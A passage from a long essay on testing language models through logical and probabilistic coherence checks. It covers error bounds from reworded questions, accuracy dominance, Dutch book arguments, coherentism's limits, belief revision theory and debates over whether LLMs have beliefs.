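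In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at zero. Playing the best move shouldn't change the value of a position, so either one of the evaluations was wrong or the move wasn't the best. We can't tell which from the inconsistency alone, but examining the position shows that the move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

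The argument also applies to questions that nobody can ever settle. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects and on altered versions of each suspect's criminal record. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the only change was a worse record. It is hard to think of a bail policy that would make both decisions right. Still, this premise is a judgment about justice, so it is less secure than a rule of chess.

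The argument assumes that the true answers don't depend on what the model says. A widely believed forecast that a bank run is likely can cause one, and the same bank might have been safe if the forecast had given a lower probability. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit forecasts that influence their own outcomes.

### How many answers must be wrong

With rewordings, a tester can say more than "at least one". Suppose the tester puts a yes-or-no question in m equivalent wordings, and the model answers yes to k of them and no to the other m − k. All m questions have the same true answer. If it is yes, the m − k noes are wrong, and if it is no, the k yeses are wrong. Therefore

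number of wrong answers ≥ min(k, m − k).

If a model gives seven yeses and three noes to ten equivalent questions, either three or seven of its answers are wrong. Its accuracy on these questions is at most 70 percent, and only 30 percent if the majority answer is wrong. Comparing the answers reveals no errors when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

Minimum error counts for separate questions can be added together. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in five wordings each. On 30 questions, the model gives the same answer to four wordings and a conflicting answer to the fifth, and it answers the rest consistently. At least 30 of its 500 answers are wrong, so the model is at most 94 percent accurate.

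The same reasoning works for other logical relations. The tester lists every combination of answers that could be true together and counts how many of the model's answers differ from each. The smallest count is the minimum number of errors. Rewordings allow only two combinations, all yes and all no, which gives the formula above. The bound can be very weak for large sets of loosely related claims. If a model asserts 100 statements that can't all be true, but any 99 of them can, the tester has proved only one error. Small checks are therefore more informative.

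Some of these errors may be due to chance. They are still errors, but averaging several runs might be enough to fix them. Fluri and colleagues measured the effect of chance by asking the same forecasting question four times without rewording it. Chance accounted for less than a fifth of the large disagreements they had found between rewordings.

A contradictory pair of answers can also be worse than no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a short proof. Suppose a true belief scores R points and a false one scores −W, with W greater than R because falsehoods do more harm than truths do good. Someone who believes two incompatible claims scores R − W at best and −2W at worst. Both are negative, so suspending judgment on both claims, which scores 0, is better whatever the facts are.

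### Accuracy dominance for credences

A credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false, so a tester can't count wrong credences in the same way. The tester can instead measure how far credences are from the truth, as the Brier score does. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth, whatever the truth is. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce based an argument about rational belief on this idea of accuracy.

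Take a model with credence a in P and b in not-P. Its total squared error is

- (1 − a)² + b² if P is true,
- a² + (1 − b)² if P is false.

Coherence requires the two credences to add up to 1. The nearest coherent pair comes from removing half the excess from each, so let d = (a + b − 1)/2 and replace a and b with a − d and b − d. If P is true, the new error is

(1 − a + d)² + (b − d)² = (1 − a)² + b² − 2d(a + b − 1) + 2d².

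Since a + b − 1 = 2d, the last two terms come to −4d² + 2d² = −2d². The same calculation for the case where P is false also gives −2d². So the correction lowers the total squared error by

2d² = (a + b − 1)²/2,

whichever way P turns out.

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to both P and not-P, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Whether P is true or false, the total squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 for the original pair and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for the coherent one. The reduction of 0.02 is small, but the model could have achieved it without learning anything about P.

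When forecasts are more incoherent, correcting them can reduce the error more. Kotawala (2026), who audits systems that combine several model calls, gives an example with four outcomes of which exactly one can occur. The forecasts are 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.375 from each makes them coherent and lowers the total squared error by 1.5²/4, or about 0.56, whichever outcome occurs. Together the original forecasts are inaccurate even if four different models supplied them.

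This always works for a geometric reason. A set of credences is a point in a space with one dimension for each statement. Each way the world could be is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. The coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these world points, and they form a solid shape with no dents. Moving from a point outside the shape to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point in the shape, including the one for the actual world, whichever that is.

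The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general theorem, which covers many other ways of scoring credences. The score must be continuous, so that small changes in credence make small changes in score, and strictly proper, which means that a coherent forecaster expects the best score from its own credences and no others. Under any such score:

1. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible world.
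2. No coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every possible world and better in some.

The second part means that a tester with no information about which world is actual can never show that a coherent set of credences should have been different.

The argument fails if the tester uses absolute error instead of squared error. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total absolute error of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 whether the claim is true or false, and no coherent pair has an error below 1 in both cases. The usual reply is that absolute error is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who is 70 percent sure of something expects an absolute error of 0.42 from reporting 0.7, but only 0.30 from reporting complete certainty.

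Even strictly proper scores can give different best corrections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the "different dominators" objection. Suppose the credences are 0.9 in P and 0.2 in not-P. Under squared error, moving to 0.85 and 0.15 gives the largest guaranteed improvement. Under a logarithmic score, moving to about 0.857 and 0.143 does, but that pair has a slightly worse squared error than the original if P is false (1.47 against 1.45). A forecaster therefore gets no unique answer about what to believe instead, but an auditor doesn't need one, because under each of these scores some coherent alternative is certain to do better.

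### The betting version

The Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed between the world wars, reaches a similar conclusion by treating credences as prices. It starts from the assumption that an agent with credence q in an event should be willing to pay up to q dollars for a contract that pays one dollar if the event occurs, and to sell it for q dollars or more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls this the fair-price assumption.

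An agent with credences of 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P will buy a $1 contract on each for 60 cents. Exactly one contract pays out, so the agent spends $1.20, collects $1, and loses 20 cents whether or not P is true. If both credences were 0.4, a bookmaker would buy both contracts from the agent for 80 cents and collect $1.

De Finetti proved that a set of credences is safe from every such combination of bets if and only if it fits some probability distribution. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that this equivalence makes the theorem valuable for testing models. A tester who checks only some rules of probability may miss a violation of the others, but if a search over all possible bets finds no guaranteed profit, the answers violate none of the rules. The search is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

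The size of the guaranteed profit also measures how far the agent's credences are from coherence. Andrews and Sarkar, who built Dutch books from models' stated probabilities, show that the largest guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single probability. If an agent has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, a bookmaker can set a 50-cent stake on each, collect 60 cents from the agent in total, and pay back 50 whichever is true. The profit is 0.1 per dollar staked, and moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.5 and 0.5, changes each credence by 0.1. So if there are correct probabilities for these events, at least one of the agent's credences is off by at least 0.1. This error bound for credences parallels the one for rewordings.

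Language models have no money and place no bets, which is an obvious objection to the betting argument. Andrews and Sarkar accept this and treat the profit purely as a measure of incoherence. The accuracy argument avoids the objection because it concerns distance from the truth. Betting arguments apply more widely in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers also use them to defend conditionalization, with bets made at different times.

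### A coherent forecaster can still do worse

For any incoherent pair of credences in P and not-P, the dominance theorem guarantees that some coherent pair has a lower error whether or not P is true. Other coherent pairs can still do worse than the incoherent one, and in the World Cup example the incoherent forecaster was more accurate. Another example is an incoherent forecaster with credences of 0.9 in P and 0.2 in not-P, and a coherent forecaster with 0.5 in each. If P is true, the incoherent forecaster has a total squared error of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the coherent forecaster has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

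The incoherent forecaster's low error need not be luck. If it gives these credences to many events and 90 percent of them occur, its average error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.45 = 0.19, still far below the coherent forecaster's 0.50. Correcting the incoherence would reduce its error only to 0.185. Ranking the two forecasters by coherence would therefore favor the less accurate one.

Defenders of the argument can accept all of this, because their claim is about individual sets of answers. Fluri and colleagues say that a failed check reveals a mistake, and the forecaster who answered 0.9 and 0.2 did make a very small one. Andrews also presents coherence as a complement to scoring forecasts against outcomes. On this view, a tester should report the size of each violation rather than treat all failures alike.

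Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes the checks for negation, rewording and expected evidence but fails others. For example, if it gives 0.5 to P and 0.5 to Q given P, it should give 0.25 to both happening, but it gives 0.5. Paleka and colleagues expect it to be difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. That seems plausible for a forecaster that answers each question separately, but it isn't guaranteed. A program that treated every basic event as an independent coin toss would pass all these checks without any information about the events. Whether coherence goes with accuracy in practice is an empirical question, and they found a correlation between the two among the models they tested.

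### Verifying that the questions are related

All of these proofs assume that the tester is right about how the questions are related, so the test still needs ground truth of a kind. If two supposedly equivalent questions differ in meaning, as the two banana questions may, a model can answer both correctly and still fail the check.

Other relations depend on facts about the world that the tester may not know. Fluri and colleagues use the rule that the men's 100-metre world record can't go up over time, but it once did. After the sprinter Ben Johnson admitted to doping, athletics officials annulled his 1987 time of 9.83 seconds, and the record rose to Carl Lewis's 9.92.

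Checking relations by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write the sets of related questions, then used another model call to reject sets that didn't fit the intended pattern, for example because the second question wasn't the negation of the first. If this verifier wrongly accepts a pair, a model may fail the check even if its answers are coherent. And if the verifier and the tested model misread a question in the same way, the model may pass a check it should have failed.

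The main reply is that relations are usually much easier to verify than answers. A beginner who can't tell who is winning a chess game can still confirm that the board has been rotated. Testers also don't have to verify every relation in advance. Fluri and colleagues suggest that people could use looser checks to find more potential errors and then vet only the failures, since a flawed relation can produce a false report of error only when a check fails.

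A tester can tolerate some flawed checks if they know roughly how many there are. If a model fails F checks and at most V of all the checks are flawed, at least F − V of the failures reveal real errors. Suppose 50 checks out of 1,000 are flawed. A model that fails 300 has made errors in at least 250 of them, but one that fails 40 may have made none. Verifying the checks carefully therefore matters more as models improve.

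Testers don't need a judge if they build the questions from a known structure. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's possible return on a given day into four ranges and asked about every combination of ranges except the empty one, which is impossible, and the full one, which is certain. That leaves 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, and a computer can use the list of ranges to work out which events include or exclude others. Andrews recommends the same procedure for other subjects, such as the weather in several cities. It suits questions that a tester can generate from a template, but someone still has to read the questions people actually bring to a model and decide how the possible answers are logically related.

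## The case that coherence cannot establish truth

Critics of coherence as a test of truth argue that no number of passed consistency checks shows that any answer is right. They can still accept that a failed check reveals an error.

### An agent that is coherent and wrong

If a language has finitely many basic sentences, all of them true, an agent can be wrong about every one and still be coherent. A Grove ranking orders possible worlds by plausibility and yields all eight AGM postulates. Suppose the agent's ranking treats the world where every basic sentence is false as the most plausible, and treats other worlds as less plausible the more basic sentences they make true. The agent then believes that every basic sentence is false, yet it never contradicts itself, accepts whatever follows from its beliefs and revises them exactly as the postulates require.

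More logical checks won't reveal this agent's errors, because all of its answers are true in some possible world, though not the actual one. With 20 basic sentences there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible worlds, so an agent could hold any of that many complete and coherent sets of opinions, only one of which is entirely correct.

A tester can use known facts about the world to rule out some possibilities, but coherence can't determine which of the remaining ones is true. For example, Argentina survived the group stage of the 2026 World Cup but didn't win the tournament. A tester who knows the rules of the competition will catch an agent that is wrong on both points, because a team can't win without surviving the group stage. But an agent that believes Argentina went out in the group stage will pass the same check, and so will one that believes it won the final.

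Philosophers call this the alternative systems objection to coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherentists try to avoid the objection by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Paul Thagard, for example, holds that reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. This is a sensible repair, but those who adopt it concede that something other than coherence has to connect beliefs to the world.

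### An agent that is coherent and uninformed

A forecaster with no information can also do well on consistency checks. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use, so a tester who only counted passes would give it 70 percent. One of the seven requires the probabilities of P and Q to have the same sum as those of "P or Q" and "P and Q", which holds when all four are 0.5.

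The program that treats every basic event as an independent coin toss passes all ten, and it can even conditionalize perfectly without learning anything. Suppose the basic events are that a certain bus runs late on each of 100 days, so that every possible sequence of 100 days has probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. After 99 late days in a row, the program's credence that the bus will be late on the last day is

(1/2¹⁰⁰) / (1/2⁹⁹) = 1/2.

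No rule of probability forbids this. To see what is wrong with it, a tester has to know something about buses.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement does sometimes support truth, and the philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why in 1946. He imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Suppose each says that A is true with probability r if it is true, and with probability 1 − r if it is false. Suppose also that the witnesses are conditionally independent, so that once we know whether A is true, one witness's report gives us no further information about what another will say. If n witnesses all say that A is true, the probabilities multiply:

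posterior odds = prior odds × (r/(1 − r))ⁿ.

If r = 0.6 and the prior odds are even, one witness raises the probability of A to 60 percent. Ten witnesses who agree multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which raises the probability to 98.3 percent.

Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a question has 101 equally likely answers, and each witness is right only one time in ten and otherwise picks one of the 100 wrong answers at random. If two independent witnesses give the same answer, it has a 55 percent chance of being correct. With three, the chance is 93 percent. This depends on the errors being scattered. If most people who don't know Australia's capital say Sydney, their agreement on Sydney is weak evidence that it is the capital.

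The formula also shows that agreement among witnesses with no credibility (r = 0.5) changes nothing, because each report multiplies the odds by 1. If r = 0.4, ten agreeing witnesses lower the probability of A from 50 percent to 1.7 percent. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that independent witnesses need no credibility of their own, because enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only explanation. Michael Huemer and later Erik Olsson proved that this is false if independence means conditional independence and a report without credibility is one that leaves the probability of A unchanged.

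In *Coherence & Confirmation*, Poston (2021) accepts the theorem but not the lesson others draw from it. He once saw an odd shadow in his toddler's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, who often played make-believe, said it too. No single event had moved him, but together they made him search the house, and there was a snake. In his view, reports can become relevant only when we notice that they fit together. That may be right about the order in which people change their minds. But the children's words were evidence because the children had seen a snake, and a tester would need some reason to think that a model's answers also depend on the facts.

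### Ten witnesses or one

If nine of the ten witnesses copy the first, the probability that all ten assert A is r if A is true and 1 − r if it is false, the same as for one witness. With r = 0.6, their agreement raises the probability of A to 60 percent instead of 98.3.

Even a slight suspicion of copying does a lot of damage. If there is a 1 percent chance that the other nine copied the first, and otherwise all ten are independent, the odds are multiplied by

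(0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.6¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 2.9,

which gives a probability of about 74 percent. Independent witnesses this unreliable would seldom all agree, so their agreement is itself a sign of copying. Under these assumptions the support peaks at six witnesses, with a probability of 87 percent. With 20 it is back to about 60.

Repeated answers from one model are much more like copies than like reports from independent witnesses. Repetition can average out sampling errors, but if the training text led the model to a false belief, asking ten times will mostly show how firmly it holds that belief. Rewording the question is better than repeating it, though the answers still come from the same model. Two models from different companies are more independent, but they have probably learned from much of the same text. How often models repeat their errors is an empirical question.

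Answers to different but related questions can also agree because the model inferred one from another. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will say that the capital is in New South Wales, because the second claim follows from the first. The Closure postulate requires this kind of inference, so the better an agent obeys the postulates, the less its answers count as independent evidence.

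A defender of coherence testing can reply that some consequences of a false belief will contradict the model's other beliefs. For example, a model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital may also know that the country's parliament meets in Canberra. This is a good reason to ask many related questions, but they help identify the false belief only if most of the model's other beliefs on the topic are true. Like the testimony of Lewis's witnesses, those beliefs must have some credibility before they are compared.

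### The impossibility theorems

A tester might score how strongly answers support one another, as well as checking whether they could all be true together. Philosophers usually call this support coherence too, but it is a matter of degree, and "mutual support" is a clearer name for it here.

Adding a claim to a set can make the set more coherent but less likely to be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made this argument in 1994, and the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates it with the claims "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly", which fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes them fit well, but all three claims are less likely to be true together than the first two. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that if a third witness reports that Tweety is a penguin, the report is new evidence and may make the whole story more probable than before. Their reply doesn't help a model that makes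 up the penguin claim to reconcile its own answers, because the made-up claim isn't new evidence.

Philosophers have proposed many numerical measures of mutual support. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, that measures of this kind can't track truth in general. Both results grant conditions that favor the coherentist:

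- The reports are conditionally independent.
- Each witness has some credibility.
- The comparison holds the witnesses' credibility fixed.
- The measure depends only on the probabilities of the claims and their logical combinations, and not on who reports them.

Bovens and Hartmann found pairs of sets whose ranking depends on how reliable the witnesses are. The invented pair below works the same way. Each set contains three claims, each asserted by a separate witness.

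| | All true | One false | Two false | All false | All true, after reports with r = 0.8 | All true, after reports with r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 10% | 30% | 0% | 60% | 54% | 21% |
| Set 2 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 64% | 20% |

The first four columns give the probabilities before any witness speaks. For set 2 with r = 0.8, the probability that all three claims are true and all three witnesses assert them is 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0512. The probability that two are false and the witnesses still assert all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.0288. The first probability is 64 percent of their sum.

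Set 2 is more likely to be true if the witnesses are reliable, and set 1 is more likely if they are less reliable. A measure of mutual support that depends only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases. Ranking either set higher is therefore wrong in one case, and a tie is wrong in both.

Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who both assert A. In this case, Shogenji's measure equals 1 divided by the prior probability of A. If that probability is 0.5, the score is 2, and if it is 0.1, the score is 10, because agreement on something unlikely is more striking. Yet if each witness has a 0.6 chance of being right (r = 0.6), their agreement raises the probability of A to 69 percent in the first case and only 20 percent in the second. Olsson treats the witnesses' reliability as uncertain and shows that a counterexample exists for every measure whose score varies at all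 in this situation. His theorem does not cover measures that always give full agreement the same score, but Bovens and Hartmann's theorem does.

*On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (Meijs and Douven, 2007) points to various ways of resisting these results. Some critics say a fair comparison should hold more things fixed. This is a better reply to Olsson than to Bovens and Hartmann, who already keep the prior probability of the whole set constant, as the table does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that if coherentists hold enough things fixed, they make mutual support track truth by definition. Huemer instead denies that conditional independence is what makes witnesses independent, but that means abandoning a concept that has proved very fruitful elsewhere.

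A more promising reply is to accept the theorems and treat coherence as a useful but fallible indicator of truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, for almost all the established measures, greater mutual support usually goes with higher probability. That is enough for a tester who can accept exceptions. But the tester still needs evidence that the indicator works for language models, whose answers don't come from independent witnesses.

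### How a true report can add errors

The AGM postulates don't guarantee that learning something true improves an agent's beliefs, so new evidence won't necessarily correct an agent that starts out wrong. Gärdenfors deliberately set truth aside when he developed the theory, and admitted that this "may strike traditional epistemologists as heretical".

Suppose a minister has resigned for health reasons, the government's budget has passed and its coalition has survived. Call these facts p, q and r. An agent believes q and r but thinks the minister is still in office, so it has made one mistake. It also thinks that the minister would resign only if the budget failed and the coalition collapsed. Its ranking is:

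| Rank | Minister | Budget | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in office | passed | survived |
| 1 | resigned | failed | collapsed |
| 2 | all six other combinations | | |

Now the agent learns that the minister has resigned. The most plausible remaining world is the one at rank 1, so the agent concludes that the budget failed and the coalition collapsed. The agent has corrected one mistake but made two new ones, even though the report was true and the revision satisfies all eight postulates.

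Niiniluoto, in *Belief Revision and Truthlikeness*, studies such cases with a measure of how close a false theory comes to the truth. The measure combines the distance from the truth to the nearest possibility the theory allows with a penalty for allowing remote ones. His example takes the true number of planets to be 9, the count astronomers accepted at the time. Someone who believes there are 19 learns, correctly, that there are either 9 or 20. The smallest change is to 20, which is further from the truth. True information can also move an agent further from the truth when it is compatible with their beliefs. Someone who believes there are 10 or 20 planets and hears the same report will conclude that there are 20. Niiniluoto identifies one safe case, in which an agent whose beliefs are all true never moves further from the truth by adding true information.

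In *Approaching the Truth via Belief Change in Propositional Languages*, Cevolani and Calandra found more cases in which true news is safe to accept. They consider beliefs and news that are lists of basic claims, such as "the minister resigned" and "the budget passed". Their agent replaces the claims that conflict with the news and keeps the others. They prove that true news the agent doesn't already believe then always brings it closer to the truth, on a measure that rewards true claims and penalizes false ones. In the example, this agent would accept the resignation, keep its other two beliefs and be right about everything.

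However, their result excludes agents that infer one claim from another, and such inferences are often correct. If the budget really had failed and brought down the coalition, the agent with the ranking above would have corrected all three beliefs on hearing of the resignation, while the agent that treats each claim separately would still have been wrong about the other two. Which agent does better depends on whether ministers in fact resign for such reasons, which coherence cannot establish.

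### Which revision rules reach the truth

A single true report can mislead an agent, but a long series of true reports may still lead it to the truth. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* describes a school of critics whose ultimate concern is finding the truth rather than conforming to intuitions about rationality. In an early result from this tradition, Kelly (1998) studied several proposed rules for repeated revision and found that their ability to reach true beliefs depends sharply on their details.

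*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, 2019) defines what it means for belief revision to find the truth. An agent receives an endless stream of observations. The stream is sound if every observation is true, and complete if every true observation eventually appears. The agent succeeds if, after some finite time, it settles permanently on the actual world. A revision rule is universal if, with a suitable starting ranking of possible worlds, it succeeds in every situation where some method could.

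They prove that conditioning, which deletes the worlds an observation rules out, is universal, as lexicographic revision is. Natural revision, which promotes only the most plausible worlds that fit an observation, is not. Their counterexample has three worlds, which can be pictured as a garden that only foxes visit, only badgers visit, or both visit. The agent can see a fox or a badger, but can never observe that either one stays away.

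Suppose both animals visit, and the agent starts with "only foxes" as most plausible, then "only badgers", then "both". Under conditioning, seeing a fox rules out "only badgers", seeing a badger rules out "only foxes", and the agent settles on "both". Under natural revision, each fox sighting moves "only foxes" to the top, and each badger sighting moves "only badgers" there. The agent switches between these two forever and never reaches "both", although it satisfies the postulates at every step and everything it sees is real. Starting with "both" at the top doesn't help, because if only foxes came, the agent would never find out.

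That last problem affects conditioning and lexicographic revision too, so even a universal rule needs a suitable starting ranking. In some infinite cases, no ordinary ranking is suitable. For example, an agent might have to find a hidden whole number from true reports that it is at most 12, at most 9 and so on, with every true report of this form eventually appearing. It can succeed by always guessing the largest number still allowed. But an agent with a Grove ranking must begin with some most plausible number, say 5. If the hidden number is 8, every report is compatible with 5, so the agent never gives it up. Baltag and colleagues prove that no AGM-like rule is universal if its starting ranking must have a most plausible world.

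The agent does better if it can also observe that something is false. With a finite set of worlds, conditioning and lexicographic revision then reach the truth from any starting ranking. The agent that started out wrong about every basic sentence would end up right about all of them. Lexicographic revision still succeeds if the stream contains finitely many false reports and each is later corrected. Conditioning doesn't, because a single false report can make it permanently delete the actual world.

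All these results assume a stream of data that is true, or at least becomes true after a while. No revision rule can supply such data, so they have to come from outside the agent. If the wholly mistaken agent treats its own answers as observations, each answer confirms what it already believes, and its beliefs never change. A tester who wants to know whether a model converges on the truth must therefore give it reports that the tester knows to be true, which requires ground truth for at least those reports.

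## The case that a model has no single set of beliefs to test

A model may not have the single belief set that belief revision theory assumes and that testers try to sample by questioning it in fresh sessions. It might produce answers without believing anything, or it might believe different things in different conversations. The modest argument that incoherence reveals error would still hold. But a contradiction can be called a failure of rational belief only if the model has beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models do.

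### Truth as the standard of correctness

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether the norm against contradictory beliefs applies to a language model depends on how developers trained it. A person who breaks this norm is irrational, whereas a toaster is arational because the norm doesn't apply to it.

They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world, but argue that this isn't enough for belief. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, while someone who falsely believes it is mistaken. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, so truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs.

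A purely pre-trained model has only learned to predict the next token of existing text, so the standard for its internal states is whether they help predict that text, not whether they are true. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the model should use the false one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that none of these states are beliefs. Norms of coherence don't apply to them either, because the model learns from text that is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from.

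Further training can change the function of the states. Developers often have people rate a model's answers and then train the model to get higher ratings. If the raters reward truth, part of the states' function becomes contributing to true answers. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera could have the same effect, as could pre-training it on text selected for being true. On this view, such models can have beliefs, and the rules of logic and probability then apply to them for the same reasons they apply to people. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters reward what they believe to be true. The standard might then be agreement with the raters rather than truth.

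The argument exempts few of the models people use, since chatbots normally go through this further training. But it makes their failures harder to interpret, because a chatbot may contradict itself either because it failed to be coherent or because it accurately learned from incoherent text. To tell these causes apart, Hofweber and colleagues propose pre-training models from scratch on partly artificial text that contains a known amount of contradiction. In their early results, the models' probabilities seemed to track that amount.

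A model can also learn contradictory beliefs from authors who are each consistent. DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* explains this with the discursive dilemma, a paradox about combining a group's opinions. Suppose one author expects a budget to pass and a minister to resign, a second expects only the budget to pass, and a third expects only the resignation. Two of the three expect the budget to pass, two expect the resignation, and two deny that both will happen. A model that adopted the majority view on each question would believe all three claims, which can't all be true. The group's experiments suggest that models form their first judgments by combining authors' views in this way. Training the models on their own written-out inferences removed much, but not all, of the inconsistency.

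Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) are more sceptical. In *How LLMs Might Think*, they suggest that if language models think at all, their thinking is probably only arational association. If so, even a model tuned for truthfulness would presumably have no more beliefs than a toaster.

### A formula for credence

Probability rules can apply to a model only if it has credences, and the probabilities it assigns are probabilities of tokens. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the gap by asking "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent to p, such as "yes" and "sure", and call the sum as(p). The sum for replies that dissent is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

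cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.42 and other forms of assent 0.08 in total. It gives "no" 0.20 and other forms of dissent 0.05. The remaining 0.25 goes to evasions, such as saying that an AI can't comment on such matters. Its credence in p is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.25), or about 0.67. A tester who counted only "yes" and "no" would get 0.42 / 0.62, or about 0.68, which is close enough for most purposes.

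The formula allows incoherent credences. If the same model, asked whether not-p, gives a probability of 0.40 to assent and 0.40 to dissent, its credence in not-p is 0.5, and its credences in p and not-p add up to 1.17 instead of 1. Hofweber and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a definition that guaranteed coherence would leave nothing to test. They also leave replies such as "I am quite sure that p" out of the formula, so that a tester can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

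The formula defines a credence for each proposition using one fixed way of asking. A different wording might yield a different number, so the formula doesn't show that the model has a credence independent of how the question is worded.

Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula captures only revealed belief, meaning what the model is disposed to answer. It fails for a model that lies, because it would count a confident lie as a high credence. They doubt whether anyone can make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces.

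### Four criteria for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model instead. They consider a model's behavior weak evidence, partly because the usual ways of getting honest opinions from people, such as paying them for accurate forecasts, don't work on a model. But researchers can read and alter every number in the model's internal computations. They can train a probe, a small separate program that takes some of those numbers and outputs whether the model treats a sentence as true.

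For Herrmann and Levinstein, an internal representation is more belief-like the better it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, covers combinations of sentences such as "A and B", and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
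- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to identify belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. Coherence alone can't identify belief because other properties of sentences, such as being something most Westerners believe, are also roughly coherent. This is the alternative systems objection applied to a model's internal states.

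There is some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern marking truth can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They also tested whether the model uses this pattern, by altering it and checking whether the model became worse at telling true statements from false ones.

The two accounts give truth and coherence different roles. Hofweber and colleagues ask what a state is for, so a state that is false most of the time could still be a belief, though a defective one. Herrmann and Levinstein ask how well the state tracks the truth, because they want beliefs to explain why models succeed. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm that a believer can violate, so a model that fails consistency checks badly may be irrational. For Herrmann and Levinstein, coherence is part of what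 makes something a belief, so the same model may have no beliefs on the matter.

Under the accuracy criterion, a tester still needs an answer key for some easy questions before she can identify a model's beliefs at all. If the representation is uniform, she can then read it on questions nobody can check.

The accounts also differ over belief revision, though less sharply. Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms for updating don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a model. If they are right, the AGM postulates for revision don't apply either. Herrmann and Levinstein leave the matter open, but note that models learn from their context and that requiring some stability within a conversation may be reasonable. Their position seems better suited to current practice, because a news report that a user pastes into a prompt works much like testimony, whatever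 its philosophical status.

### Goldstein's argument from word prediction

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a model's outputs will be incoherent even if its token probabilities are perfectly coherent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked about A, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent. But if the software always picks the most probable token, the model answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which is contradictory.

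The same happens when a tester asks for probabilities. Suppose the model divides its token probabilities among three views of how likely A and B are:

| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model's most probable answer is 30 percent for A, 40 percent for B, and 30 percent for "A or B". It gives 30 percent for "A or B" because the last two views agree on that number and have a combined weight of 0.6. If the model traded $100 contracts at these prices, buying one on A and one on B and selling one on "A or B", it would pay a total of $70, receive $30, and lose $40 whatever happened.

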